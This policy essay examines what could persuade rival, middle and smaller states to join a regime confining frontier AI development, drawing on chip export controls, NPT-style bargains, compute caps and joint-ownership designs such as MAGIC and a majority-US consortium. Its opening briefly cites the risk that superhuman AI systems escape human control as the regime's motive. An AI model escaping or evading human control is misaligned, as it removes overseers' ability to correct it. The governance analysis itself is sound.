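# What could persuade outside states to join a regime that consolidates frontier AI development

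## What outside states would give up and what they could be offered

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Some researchers expect this competition to end badly, because developers who fear losing will cut corners on safety, or because systems much smarter than people may escape human control. One type of remedy is a consolidation regime, which would confine frontier development to a single project, or to a few closely supervised projects, and forbid it everywhere else. The regime would bind only the states that accept it, so its designers have to explain why a state that does not run the project should agree not to develop frontier AI itself.

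Proposals differ on who would run the regime. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The research group Forethought gives a more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would buy shares in a joint project, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and every member would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

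The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the building of superintelligence, has a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt frontier training everywhere until someone can show how to do it safely. Nobody would get their own project under that draft, but states that refused to join would pose the same problem.

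A regime that slowed down for safety would eventually lose its lead to whichever state ignored it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses a formal model with illustrative numbers, in which a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower slows down because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer spread as the gap closes. Forethought proposes pooling enough money for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project could pause at dangerous moments, but this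 helps only while no outsider is close behind.

### Three kinds of outside state

A rival with its own frontier developers has the most to lose. If the United States leads the regime, that rival is China. By joining, it would give up the chance to reach the most powerful systems first and the protection its own programme provides against an American lead. The draft by Scher and colleagues illustrates the limits China might have to accept. No state could train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that go into training), and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, already exceeded the training limit, at about 4 × 10^24 operations. China would therefore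 have to stop work that its companies do routinely and let foreigners check that it had stopped. A halt would bind the United States too, but under a consolidation regime the American-led project would continue, and the gap would widen for as long as China complied.

No capable middle power is near the frontier alone, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to get there in January 2025, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that European and other mid-sized economies could probably assemble enough computing power between them to produce frontier models within a few years, but concedes that keeping up afterwards would take far more investment. It also counts 87 of the 100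 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous, because it includes people from those countries who have long worked in the United States.

Middle powers that joined would give up this collective option, and they might also lose leverage. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply parts of the chip industry that are hard to replace. Forethought suggests that middle powers could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, though it admits this is far outside what politicians now consider. A middle power that signed a permanent agreement to keep supplying the leader would no longer have that leverage.

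Most states have no prospect of a frontier programme, so they would not have one to give up, but they would risk becoming dependent on whoever provides the shared benefits. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider might attach conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use only its cloud services. They also point out that a country that has planned around shared benefits is worse off after a sudden withdrawal than if it had never received them. These states still matter to the regime because chips can be moved, and a country with cheap electricity and no AI industry could host a data centre for someone else's forbidden project.

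States can move between these groups. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that incentives at signing may be sensitive to the capability gap between the leading state and the next one. Middle powers would become a rival if they successfully pooled their resources, and a rival that lost its chip supply would start to bargain like a middle power.

### When a state joins

An inducement is something of value that a state receives on condition that it joins and keeps the rules. Whether it works depends on the state's outside option, meaning what the state can expect if it refuses and goes its own way. A state joins if the value of the offer, discounted by the chance that the provider will not honour it, exceeds the outside option:

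p × V + (1 − p) × L > O

V is what membership is worth if the provider keeps its promises, minus the costs of inspection and compliance. L is what the state has left if it shows restraint and the provider then breaks its promises. p is the state's estimate of the chance that the provider keeps its promises, and O is the outside option. L is a separate term because it can be very low, even negative, for a state that has dismantled its programme in the meantime.

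Gan uses a simpler version, in which a country accepts only if mutual restraint, minus the cost of monitoring it, is worth more to it than the race that would follow a refusal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce agreements, divides the value of refusing into three parts: the chance of winning a race, the value of victory, and the chance that the race ends in disaster. A state that is likely to win, prizes victory and sees little risk of disaster will refuse. With other plausible values, even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning could do better by signing.

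An example with invented numbers shows how the same offer can persuade a middle power but not a rival. The two states value the frontier equally and trust the provider equally, and differ only in their chance of reaching the frontier alone.

| (invented numbers) | Middle power | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the frontier alone | 10% | 40% |
| Value of reaching it / of failing | 150 / 15 | 150 / 15 |
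| Outside option | 28.5 | 69 |
| Value of the offer if honoured / if broken | 50 / 5 | 50 / 5 |
| Chance that the provider honours it | 80% | 80% |
| Value of joining | 41 | 41 |
| Result | joins | refuses |

The middle power would join even if it put the chance of the provider keeping its word as low as 53 percent. More trust alone would not persuade the rival, because complete confidence in the provider would raise the value of joining only to 50, well short of the 69 it would need. With trust at 80 percent, the offer would have to be worth more than 85 for the rival to join.

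The other route is to make staying out worse. The rival would accept the original offer if its chance of succeeding alone fell below about 19 percent, for example because export controls had cut off its supply of chips. Scher and colleagues propose threats that would have the same effect. They keep economic sanctions in reserve for reluctant states, and their coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if it had to.

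Fear of catastrophe also makes staying out less attractive relative to joining, but mainly for the rival. The rival would join on the original terms if it believed that racing carried a chance of just over 40 percent of a disaster that would wipe out everything it valued, and that its own signature would remove the danger. A middle power would face the same risk whether or not it signed, because the two leaders would keep racing, so it would need some other benefit in return for signing.

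### What an offer could contain

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing broadly, as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI. They sort the options by whether countries receive resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money.

Development resources are compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that AI needs), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Giving these away is risky for a consolidation regime, since a forbidden frontier programme needs the same things. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and leads a laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Lending resources is safer than giving them away. States could build a common pool of compute, as European governments did with equipment for particle physics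 at CERN, or subsidise cloud services, which the provider can expand, reduce or end.

Belfield makes chips the main inducement at every stage of his scheme. Under what he calls a Secure Chips Agreement, only states that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. How generous this offer is depends on the access a state had before. A state that could already buy the chips freely would see the agreement as a new restriction with an exemption for states that comply.

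Access to systems can mean consumer applications, an API (a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the provider's machines), or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The value of access depends on what the market already supplies. In January 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though not in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A promise of ordinary access would therefore add little for Japan, or for China, which has its own models. The offer would be worth more only if the regime kept its best systems off the open market and reserved them for states that comply. It also depends on a working internet connection. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent of people were online in 2023.

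Outside states could be offered money through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or payments from a global fund. Forethought would reserve 10 percent of the joint project's equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, each equal portion would be less than 0.03 percent of the project. Even that could be a large sum for a small state if AGI is as profitable as its developers hope, but it would do little to persuade a government that thinks it might own the whole project.

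Two further inducements, security guarantees and decision rights, fall outside this three-way division. Security guarantees could include protection in a war, help against cyberattacks and bioweapons, or a pledge not to use AI against the state that signs. Decision rights would give a state a say over when the project trains a new model, how the model should behave, or who may use it. These two inducements address a rival's reasons for racing most directly, because a dividend would do little to reassure a government that fears domination.

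Offers will probably combine several incentives. In Forethought's plan, a non-member that stops training frontier models gets cheap but restricted access, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and its share of the equity. A country that keeps training loses all of this and all AI-related trade with the members.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

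These inducements differ in how much they change the balance of power between giver and recipient. Benefit sharing, in a narrower sense than the one Dennis and colleagues use, means giving others money, technology or services without changing that balance much, such as through a development grant or monitored access to a model. Power sharing does change it, and includes handing over the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology or a veto over deployment. The line is blurry, because a very large income that the provider can never revoke would also strengthen the recipient, and a seat on a committee confers power only if the committee makes decisions.

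The distinction matters most for a rival, to which benefits alone would look like a poor trade. If it gave up its own frontier programme for revocable services, it would end up weaker and reliant on the goodwill of the state it was competing with. If it expects the leader to become too strong to challenge, it may doubt that the leader will keep any promise, and in the extreme case it may prefer to attack the leader's data centres while it still can.

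But power sharing carries risks for the regime. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model without the developer, modify it, or lose it to a thief, and the regime exists to prevent all three. A provider can limit these risks by sharing a model one to three generations old, sharing a narrow medical model instead of a general one, monitoring how the recipient uses the model, or slowing it down. Each of these measures also makes the offer less attractive to the recipient. Granting API access carries little risk because the provider can cut it off, but for the same reason the recipient can't fully count on it.

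### The terms of the nuclear bargain

Many of these ideas borrow from nuclear diplomacy. In *Atoms for Peace*, delivered to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, US President Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store it and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and electricity generation. Sharing nuclear technology for such purposes may also have helped some states towards a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed on 1 July 1968, made restraint a legal duty. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make them, receive them or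 seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, with no deadline beyond "an early date". Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so no later entrant could gain that status by building a bomb. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and it remains in force, but *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that their 2026 review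 conference deadlocked over Iran.

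## The case for trading restraint for benefits, as in the nuclear treaty

The nuclear treaty backs its promise of peaceful technology with a trade rule. Belfield points out that Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. A government that wanted nuclear power therefore had a practical reason to let inspectors in. Several researchers would apply the same logic to AI by providing advanced chips, AI services or money to states that accept limits on dangerous development and withholding them from states that refuse.

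A state that regulates its AI developers strictly, or gives up frontier development, may lose income and security. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues that AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, in which the first countries to develop it capture an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. If those countries then forbade everyone else to develop frontier AI, they would be asking poorer states to make their disadvantage permanent. A poor state could reasonably accept the same rule if it were guaranteed a share of the gains.

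Leading states have their own reasons to share benefits. A catastrophe that began in a lightly regulated country could reach them, and their companies could move there to escape the rules at home. O'Keefe also thinks that an American plan for shared prosperity would be an attractive alternative to China's development programmes. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on US strategy, adds that sharing income or giving monitored access to models could help the United States keep its lead, which would leave more time for safety work.

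Chips appeal to the designers of these schemes because supplying them only to members can make joining more valuable and leave non-members worse off.

### Chips as reward and penalty

O'Keefe's proposal has three commitments. First, members would regulate AI at home, so that any frontier system built or used on their territory met common standards against catastrophic risks. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing. Second, the states that gain most from frontier AI would fund programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South. Recipients could choose from subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Third, members would coordinate export controls on chips, and could extend them to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights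 of high-risk models.

A central organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance, and a state that failed could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. When O'Keefe wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make those chips.

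O'Keefe concedes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He therefore wants recipient states to help write the terms from the start. But a state could collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement, so the benefits have to be valuable to the recipient but stop being useful if it breaches the agreement.

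Belfield gives the two halves of the bargain to separate institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, a combination of duties he takes from the IAEA. The benefits it offered could include training, help with computing infrastructure and joint projects for public purposes. The Secure Chips Agreement, introduced in the previous section, would supply the pressure, and Belfield would build it up in four steps:

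1. Members give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and record its owner in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Each company that handles a chip becomes responsible for it, and auditors make random checks for smuggling.
3. Manufacturers add security features. A chip could prove its location by how quickly it answers a signal, for example, or slow down unless it regularly received a valid certificate.
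4. Members stop selling these chips to states that do not follow the agency's safeguards, and reconsider if a state comes into compliance.

Belfield expects the last step to work because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations make old ones uncompetitive within months or years, so a state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. The supply is also more concentrated than in the nuclear case. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could therefore run the agreement without waiting for other states. They would also have a motive, since none of them would want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their regulation the way a tax haven undercuts taxes.

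The burden on ordinary commerce would be small. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 chips overall. Belfield expects more trouble from large importers without effective frontier regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which could resent the new condition.

He also assumes that American export controls will keep affecting the whole world market, so that joining the agreement would free many states from a restriction they already face. That looked less certain by the time he posted the paper. The Biden administration had written a rule that sorted countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect.

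### Access to markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes making access to trade the main benefit of joining. An International AI Organization would certify each country's system of regulation and leave the supervision of individual companies to national authorities. To be certified, a country would have to adopt minimum safety standards and show that it could enforce them. The standards might require licences for training runs above 10^24 operations, for the companies that conduct them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

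Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. The import ban would hurt countries that sell AI products or use AI in their exports, while countries that mostly buy AI would be hurt more by the export ban.

The scheme copies how civil aviation is regulated. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and if American regulators judge a country's oversight inadequate, they can bar its airlines from the United States. The agency doesn't penalize countries itself, but few countries want to lose access to the largest markets.

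Trade penalties work only if members impose them, and each member would prefer to let the others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that write the trade restrictions into their own law, so that it would take political effort to avoid enforcement rather than to begin it. They admit that this makes the agreement harder to launch, and that the departure of a few large markets could start a wider collapse.

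The design tries to give every type of state a reason to take part. States with leading companies would keep their export markets, and their own regulators would stand between those companies and foreign inspectors who might learn trade secrets. Poorer states could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them instead of paying to build their own technical agency. The organisation, or a separate body, would also share safe AI technology.

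Similar systems have changed national rules elsewhere. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the main international recommendations against money laundering in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, though they acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. They also cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite far more passengers, but better aircraft surely account for some of that. More importantly, a country that adopts aviation standards keeps its airlines. These cases show that market access can persuade governments to regulate an industry, but giving one up is a much bigger concession.

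All three designs would let states continue to develop frontier AI under supervision, whether as members of Chips for Peace, by meeting Belfield's safeguards or by being certified. A consolidation regime would forbid such development outside the authorised projects, so it would need to offer states more than these designs do, or threaten worse consequences.

### What the draft treaties promise

Draft treaties with stricter limits tend to be vague about benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) borrows some principles from the nuclear treaty, but its article on sharing benefits, Article VII, is a single sentence. In it, states undertake to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The article doesn't specify which goods will be shared, who will provide them, how much they will provide or by when. It also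 doesn't reserve the benefits for members, so a state could hope to receive them without signing. The clause therefore gives states little reason to join, though it may make the treaty fairer.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could carry out AI activities that are acceptable under international supervision, or own chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The benefit of joining is mostly permission to keep an AI industry. Members would also promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop the development of superintelligence in non-member states.

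Belfield expects that critics could accuse his Secure Chips Agreement, like the nuclear treaty, of creating an unfair divide between states. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this grievance. They point out that the nuclear treaty limits the spread of a weapon that already existed, whereas they want to prevent superintelligence from existing at all, so no member would have it.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, consider the bargain from the recipients' side. They worry that AI development could exclude billions of people, especially in the Global Majority, a term for the countries outside the rich West, which hold most of the world's population. The framework, published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.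 It also lists what a country needs before it can use these benefits. Those prerequisites matter to the bargain because a government with no means of running AI services would gain little from free access to them.

Wiaterek and Snoeij, two members of the same team, distinguish benefits that spread through ordinary markets from those that someone distributes deliberately in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025). Their example of deliberate distribution is the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits. They also stress that rivalry between the United States and China influences who receives what. That rivalry could weaken a conditional offer, because a government that both powers are courting may get the technology without promising restraint to either. Dennis and colleagues note that people now associated with the Trump administration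 have called for promoting American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets.

### Which goods could play the part of reactors

Civil nuclear technology was suitable to offer in exchange for restraint because many governments wanted it, few could supply it, and reactors needed fuel and maintenance for decades. The benefit offered by an AI regime should have similar properties and do little to help a forbidden AI programme.

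Advanced chips are scarce and need regular replacement, but they are also what a secret frontier project would most need. Belfield describes a possible compromise in which manufacturers limit how fast chips exchange data, making it difficult to join thousands of them into a cluster for frontier training. Members could then export the limited chips to states they would not trust with normal ones. These chips would be the closest equivalent to reactor fuel, which can generate power but needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

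Medical and scientific AI is further from the frontier when it is built for a narrow purpose. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is an example, but its developer has already released it, so nobody can now offer it as a reward. A regime would have to offer newer systems, or the staff and equipment to use existing ones. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends that the US government support valuable applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. This could help even without a treaty, because a government whose hospitals and ministries have the tools they want has less reason to pay for a national frontier project.

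Defensive cyber tools would appeal to states that fear attacks by more advanced powers, and because the tools need constant updating, the provider would keep its leverage. But as Trager and colleagues note, a security firm and an attacker may use AI to search for vulnerabilities in the same way. A provider could share only the repairs and keep the tool, but it would learn where the recipient's systems were weak. A state that distrusts the provider might not accept such help.

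### Can peaceful and dangerous AI be separated?

The cyber example points to a general objection, which is that harmless and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A reactor and a bomb are different objects, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. But the same general-purpose AI model may help one user design a medicine and another design a poison. Narrow systems can also become dangerous. Trager and colleagues cite a case in which small changes to a molecule-design system produced unexpectedly dangerous capabilities, and they conclude that no technical feature reliably identifies misuse. Hardware poses a similar problem. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and O'Keefe calls this difference the most glaring flaw in the nuclear analogy.

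Belfield replies that the regime should control the training process instead of the finished software. Software is intangible, but frontier training needs expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. In 2024 he suggested that by 2030 a training run could be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could monitor a facility of that size much as they monitor an enrichment plant, without having to judge each user's intentions.

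Most draft agreements follow this approach and limit the number of operations used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and shows that the limits vary widely. One of them, a treaty by Tolga Bilge, would reserve larger training runs for an international laboratory and ban the largest outright.

| Proposal | Special rules begin at | Ban begins at |
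|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23 (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 (suggested licensing level) | no fixed limit |

For comparison, GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10^21 operations to train, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. Miotti's ban covers the possession and use of models as well as their development, so GPT-4, at twenty times his limit, would be forbidden. Countries would give up systems their citizens had used for years in return for the benefits of weaker ones. A looser limit would leave the regime more to share, but some of the models it allowed might be dangerous.

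Any fixed limit also becomes less accurate over time, because better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations. Miotti proposes that states revise the limits every year, while other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest every couple of months. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, algorithms improved dramatically, or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

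O'Keefe relies more on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Models without them would fall outside the agreement, and members could release many of the others with technical safeguards. But Scholefield and colleagues find that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. They cite an argument that when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, this is better evidence that it is safe than a pass would be that it is dangerous. That would suit benefit sharing, since the provider mainly needs to know which models it can safely offer. However, the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

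Someone who holds a model can also modify it after the test. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so controlling large data centres would not help much once copies had spread. The proponents' reply is therefore fairly strong for services that the provider hosts and can monitor, but much weaker for model weights. For chips, it depends on hardware limits that manufacturers have yet to show can withstand a determined state.

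### Whether the designs reach a rival

Most of these schemes are aimed at states without a frontier programme. The Oxford framework concentrates on the Global Majority. O'Keefe would build Chips for Peace around the United States and its democratic allies and admit most states that accepted the terms. He leaves open whether members must be democracies. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the export controls, and American fears of espionage.

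Trager and colleagues want the leading AI states, including China, to take part. China already accepts a similar arrangement in aviation, where it recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet international minimum standards. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that great powers agree less about AI than they did about nuclear proliferation, when every nuclear-armed state wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. With AI, each power might see inspections as a chance to study its rivals' companies.

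Their scheme also excludes AI that a government builds for its military or intelligence services. China or the United States could obtain a certificate for its companies while continuing a frontier programme under its armed forces. Trager and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that private companies lead the field, that arms control is slow, and that civilian rules would prepare the way for military ones. These are good reasons to begin with companies, but they do little for a consolidation regime, which would most need to stop the project that a rival government considers vital to its security.

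The drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues would bind rivals directly, but through a halt that applies to all of them. China's main reason to sign would be that the United States was stopping too, and the promised benefits would matter much less.

Chips are the one good in these designs that might attract China as well as smaller states. Belfield observes that export controls cut China off from the most advanced chips, while a Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer a way to loosen the controls if China gave verifiable assurances. An allowance of chips with limited connections might let Chinese companies serve more users without training frontier models. The value of that offer depends on how long China needs foreign suppliers. O'Keefe warns that if China builds an independent chip industry, the arrangement would be seriously weakened unless China were a member, and by then access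 to chips would no longer be a reason for it to join.

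## The case for a jointly owned AGI project

A share in the frontier project would keep its value even if China could make all the chips it needed. A state that receives only chips, services or money has no say over what the project builds or how its owners use the results. Some researchers therefore think states will give up their own programmes only if they become part-owners of the one that remains.

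The value of a share depends on how powerful the project becomes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading project will gain more power over the rest of the world if AI improves quickly, the rapid improvement lasts, and the project doesn't need outside suppliers. Nobody knows whether these conditions will hold, but the evidence doesn't rule them out. If they did hold, nobody could force the project's owner to keep a promise of grants or cheap services. A part-owner with votes or physical control of the machines might still be able to stop the project from acting against it.

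Ownership can mean votes, a share of the profits or possession of the model weights, and a treaty could grant any of these without the others. Iran, for example, held a stake in the uranium enrichment company Eurodif but never received enriched uranium from it. Four proposals for joint AI projects divide these rights very differently.

### A single laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal. A global moratorium would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power everywhere except at a single multinational consortium. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations, the same as in Miotti's treaty.

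Each member would require the cloud companies on its territory to block these runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of the jobs they run. Members would also check each other's enforcement. Because a state outside the agreement could build its own data centre, members would refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to non-members and to members that broke the rules. At the time of the paper, one researcher estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that number to grow as chips become cheaper, and would lower the limit as algorithms improve.

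In return, members would receive what the consortium produced. The first results would probably be scientific, such as successors to the protein model AlphaFold or new medical treatments. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so the consortium could give it to every member after checking that it was safe. General-purpose systems would come later. If they automated a large part of the economy, members would have to divide the profits. The paper calls for an equitable division but gives no formula for it and no voting rules.

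A small state might accept such loose terms, since it has no frontier programme to lose. China would want to know whether it could delay a training run or block the use of a model against it, and the proposal doesn't cover either power. China might also wait a long time for any benefit. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build safer versions, and stop if it couldn't prove them safe. That caution is the purpose of the project, but members would have given up their own programmes without knowing when they would get something better.

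Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the moratorium works best if every country joins, but that each additional country with access to the research is another route by which it could leak. They want the facility to be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and to be among the most secure on Earth, cut off from the internet, with strict background checks and prison terms for staff who reveal secrets. As a compromise, they would let many states join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. Even members would see research only after it had been vetted, because a technique for making small models more capable could also make the largest ones far more powerful.

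They expect states without access to the research to join anyway, for the economic benefits and the added safety. That is plausible for most countries, but without access China would again be relying on benefits that others controlled. Giving it access would mean that the United States had to admit the scientists it would most suspect of spying. The paper's main precedent for secrecy is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Belfield notes that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and several Americans passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

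The paper states that it does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. It only sketches a route in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development impose national moratoria, turn these into a treaty, and then found the consortium. The United States and China could champion the project together and commit early and credibly to letting all other nations take part. This leaves out the hardest step, which is persuading China to stop its own development before the institution meant to compensate it exists.

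### An American majority with foreign shareholders

Forethought's plan, by William MacAskill, is much more specific about votes and money. MacAskill puts political feasibility first, so he gives the United States most of the control. The other founders would be the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. China could join only later, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join.

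Countries would get votes according to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the eight other founders would hold 15 percent between them. The plan reserves another 10 percent for countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could also buy shares, but only non-voting ones.

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include how the model should behave, when to deploy it, when to release its weights, whom to exclude, and changes to the treaty. The United States could block any of them, since no proposal could reach two thirds of the votes without it. Any four of the other founders could also block one. This rule would be the main source of the other founders' influence, as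 they would hold an average of less than 2 percent of the equity each.

China would have no such protection. Even if it bought the entire 23 percent and received its portion of the reserved equity, it would hold about 24 percent, but it would need more than a third to block a major decision without allies. It would receive a large share of the profits, the right to buy frontier chips, and voting rights, though the other members could outvote it.

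Votes also give countries little control if one government can seize the computers. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have kill switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds agreed. Shamir's secret sharing, a known method for this, splits a key into pieces so that, for example, any six of nine holders could reconstruct it, but five would learn nothing about it.

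MacAskill concedes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States might not accept the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. The encryption protects stored copies of the model well, but a model normally has to be decrypted on the machines that run it, and half of those would be in the United States. These safeguards would make an American takeover harder, but they would reassure China only indirectly, since the founders alone would hold the switches and the keys.

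On the other hand, members would give up less under this plan than under MAGIC. They would need approval only for training runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in MAGIC, and would have to show that such a model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. A temporary treaty is easier to sign, but members would negotiate its replacement when the project might already have AGI. A state that had stopped its own programme years earlier would then have little to bargain with.

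### Intelsat as the model

The plan borrows heavily from Intelsat, an international organisation that states founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Intelsat is a neglected alternative to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI's uses will probably be mostly commercial rather than military or scientific. They say Intelsat shows that several states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that both the United States and its allies gained more than they would have if the United States had acted alone. MacAskill also borrows Intelsat's approach of starting with a small group, which can reach agreement faster.

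Intelsat is good evidence that allies will invest in a project that the United States dominates, but much weaker evidence that rivals will. The Soviet Union stayed out, and in 1971 it founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies. Intersputnik did little harm because two satellite networks can operate side by side, whereas a second AGI project would defeat the purpose of consolidation.

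MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have fairly muted effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to make AI do what people intend. If he is right on both points, there is less need for a monopoly.

### An allied partnership without votes

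Belfield models his partnership on the F-35 fighter jet programme. The United States led it, allies shared the costs, and a private company, Lockheed Martin, was the main contractor. Partners fell into three tiers that reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received, and how early they got the aircraft. The AI version would include American companies and allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth.

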